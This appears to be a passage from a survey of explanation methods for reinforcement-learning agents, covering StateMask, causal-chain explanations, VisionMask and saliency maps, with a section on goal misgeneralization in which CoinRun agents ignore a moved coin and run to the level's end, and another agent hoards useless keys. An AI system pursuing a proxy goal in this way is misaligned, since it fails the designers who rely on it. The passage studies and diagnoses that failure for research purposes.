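*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies the steps that matter most to the final reward. It leaves the trained agent unchanged and adds a second network that, at each step, either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. This network learns to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the total reward close to the original. The critical steps are those at which it keeps the agent's action. In Pong, these are the frames in which the ball approaches the agent's paddle, since random moves do little harm while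 the ball is flying away. In one Connect 4 game, they included the opening move and the last two moves.

Across ten games, replacing the actions at unimportant steps changed the average reward by about 5 per cent on average and 15 per cent at most. Retraining agents from the start of the critical steps raised win rates by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points in the four games reported in the main text. When 41 participants compared four methods on videos of another game, 71 per cent preferred StateMask for a near-optimal agent and 59 per cent for a weaker one. They were asked which explanation best matched their intuition, so their preferences don't measure how faithful each explanation was to the policy.

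Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss steps whose effects cancel out. If random actions would lose a point at one step and gain a point at another, randomizing both leaves the total unchanged, so both steps can seem unimportant. The method also requires a simulator when random actions would be dangerous.

Knowing when an action matters does not explain the action, but it could help a designer choose which frames to examine with saliency maps. A few critical frames are probably more informative than the same number of random ones. A designer who examines only critical frames could still miss a shortcut that is harmless in training, because a policy may follow a spurious input at steps where the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome and then cause damage when conditions change.

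Madumal and colleagues use a causal model of the task to explain what an action leads to. As Gajcin and Dusparic describe it, a person draws a graph showing which features affect which others and which action produces each effect. Linear regression on recorded play then estimates the strength of the effects. To explain why the agent chose one action over another, the method compares the chains of effects that lead from each action to the reward. It includes only the first and last link of each chain to keep the explanation short.

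In Breakout, such a chain might run from hitting the ball at the left side of the wall, to opening a tunnel, to getting the ball behind the wall, to destroying many bricks, to scoring points. This would correctly explain what the shot does in the game, but it wouldn't describe the policy. An agent that aims left out of habit would get the same causal explanation for the shot as one that looks for tunnels. The method therefore needs a separate check on what the policy responds to. It also depends on the person who draws the graph.

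### Why this action and not another

People often ask why an agent did one thing instead of another. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method by van der Waa and colleagues for answering this, which runs the agent's policy and an alternative from the same starting point for a fixed number of steps, then lists the outcomes that only one of them reached. In the grid world, the agent might reach the lock within six steps only if it crosses the ice instead of going around.

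Zuo and colleagues look for the contrast in the current frame. Their method, VisionMask, learns a separate mask for every possible action. The chosen action's mask should lead the agent to that action, and the other masks should lead it away from that action. For the chasing policy at the start of this section, the ball should be in the mask for "up" but not in the mask for "down". For the fleeing policy, the reverse should be true. Labelling each map with an action therefore distinguishes the two policies, which ordinary saliency maps can't do. It doesn't distinguish the chasing policy from the policy that always moves up when the ball is away from the paddle, because in this frame the ball makes both move up.

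In the paper's 2025 version, the agent chose its original action 99.6 per cent of the time when given Seaquest frames masked by VisionMask. With SARFA, an earlier method designed to score one chosen action, it did so 44.8 per cent of the time. In a highway driving task, the figures were 98.1 and 97.6 per cent, so VisionMask's advantage depends heavily on the environment. Of 63 people who saw nine of the agents' decisions with VisionMask's maps, over 89 per cent said the maps helped them understand the decisions. The study asked only for their opinion, so it does not show whether the maps helped them predict what an agent would do.

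A mask can highlight sensible objects without explaining how each one affected the action. In one of the Seaquest examples, the agent was firing at a shark behind it, and the mask highlighted both the shark and the oxygen bar. When the researchers removed the shark, the agent stopped firing, so the shark was a reason for the shot, but the role of the oxygen bar is still unknown. Zuo and colleagues plan to combine the masks with information about long-term goals and future rewards, which the masks don't include.

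### Which goal the actions serve

Two agents can respond to the same inputs in the same way throughout training and still pursue different goals. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

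The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but acts as if pursuing a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the result. A success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

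Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agents' value functions responded to. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimated value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps of the value function highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps alone suggested that the wall mattered more, but could not rule out that the coin mattered too. It was also hard to tell from them whether an object raised or lowered the value, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it. The comparison with and without the coin was therefore more informative than the maps.

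The value function had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. A designer might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent was trying to reach the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. If the policy had followed the value function, the agent would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

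This result means that a value map can identify a proxy that the policy doesn't use. The same problem makes reward decomposition less reliable for agents whose policy and value function are separate outputs, though not for an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value. The result also means that there may be no input to remove. Masking the wall and retraining would still leave "move right" as a perfect strategy on the training levels, because the direction of movement is part of the agent's behaviour and not something on the screen.

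Changing the training levels worked much better. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the failure, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

In another task, the agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. A saliency map that highlighted keys in training would have raised no suspicion, because an agent whose goal was to open chests would need keys too.

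Langosco and colleagues also tried to infer goals from behaviour alone. In a 20-by-20 grid, they compared how well two kinds of explanation predicted a path. One assumed that a goal-directed agent was heading for some square, and the other assumed a fixed reaction to whatever was directly ahead. For a path that led to the goal's old location, the probability of goal-directed behaviour came out above 99.9 per cent, so the method correctly classified the failure as competent pursuit of the wrong goal. For a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the probability was about 7 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

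P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

This requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. The researchers concede that these priors are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. For a game like CoinRun, moving the coin is still a more practical test.

### When the full reason is unnecessary

A designer can often act on a saliency map without knowing the full reason for an action. If the ball were irrelevant to the task, the chasing and fleeing policies would both need it masked, and their identical maps would be enough to locate it. Similarly, a designer who sees that a car relies on its brake light can mask the light without knowing whether the network brakes when the light is on or when it is off. The full reason matters more when the task needs the input, because the fault then lies in how the policy uses that input,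 and masking it would make the policy worse.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which introduced blur maps, concludes that satisfying explanations will require "not one, but many techniques". But the alternatives need more than a blur map does. Counterfactual states require a separate generator for each agent, reward decomposition has to be part of the agent's training, and a causal model requires someone who already understands the task. A blur map needs only the trained network and a few hundred runs of it per frame, so it is a reasonable place to start when the designer doesn't yet know which input to suspect.
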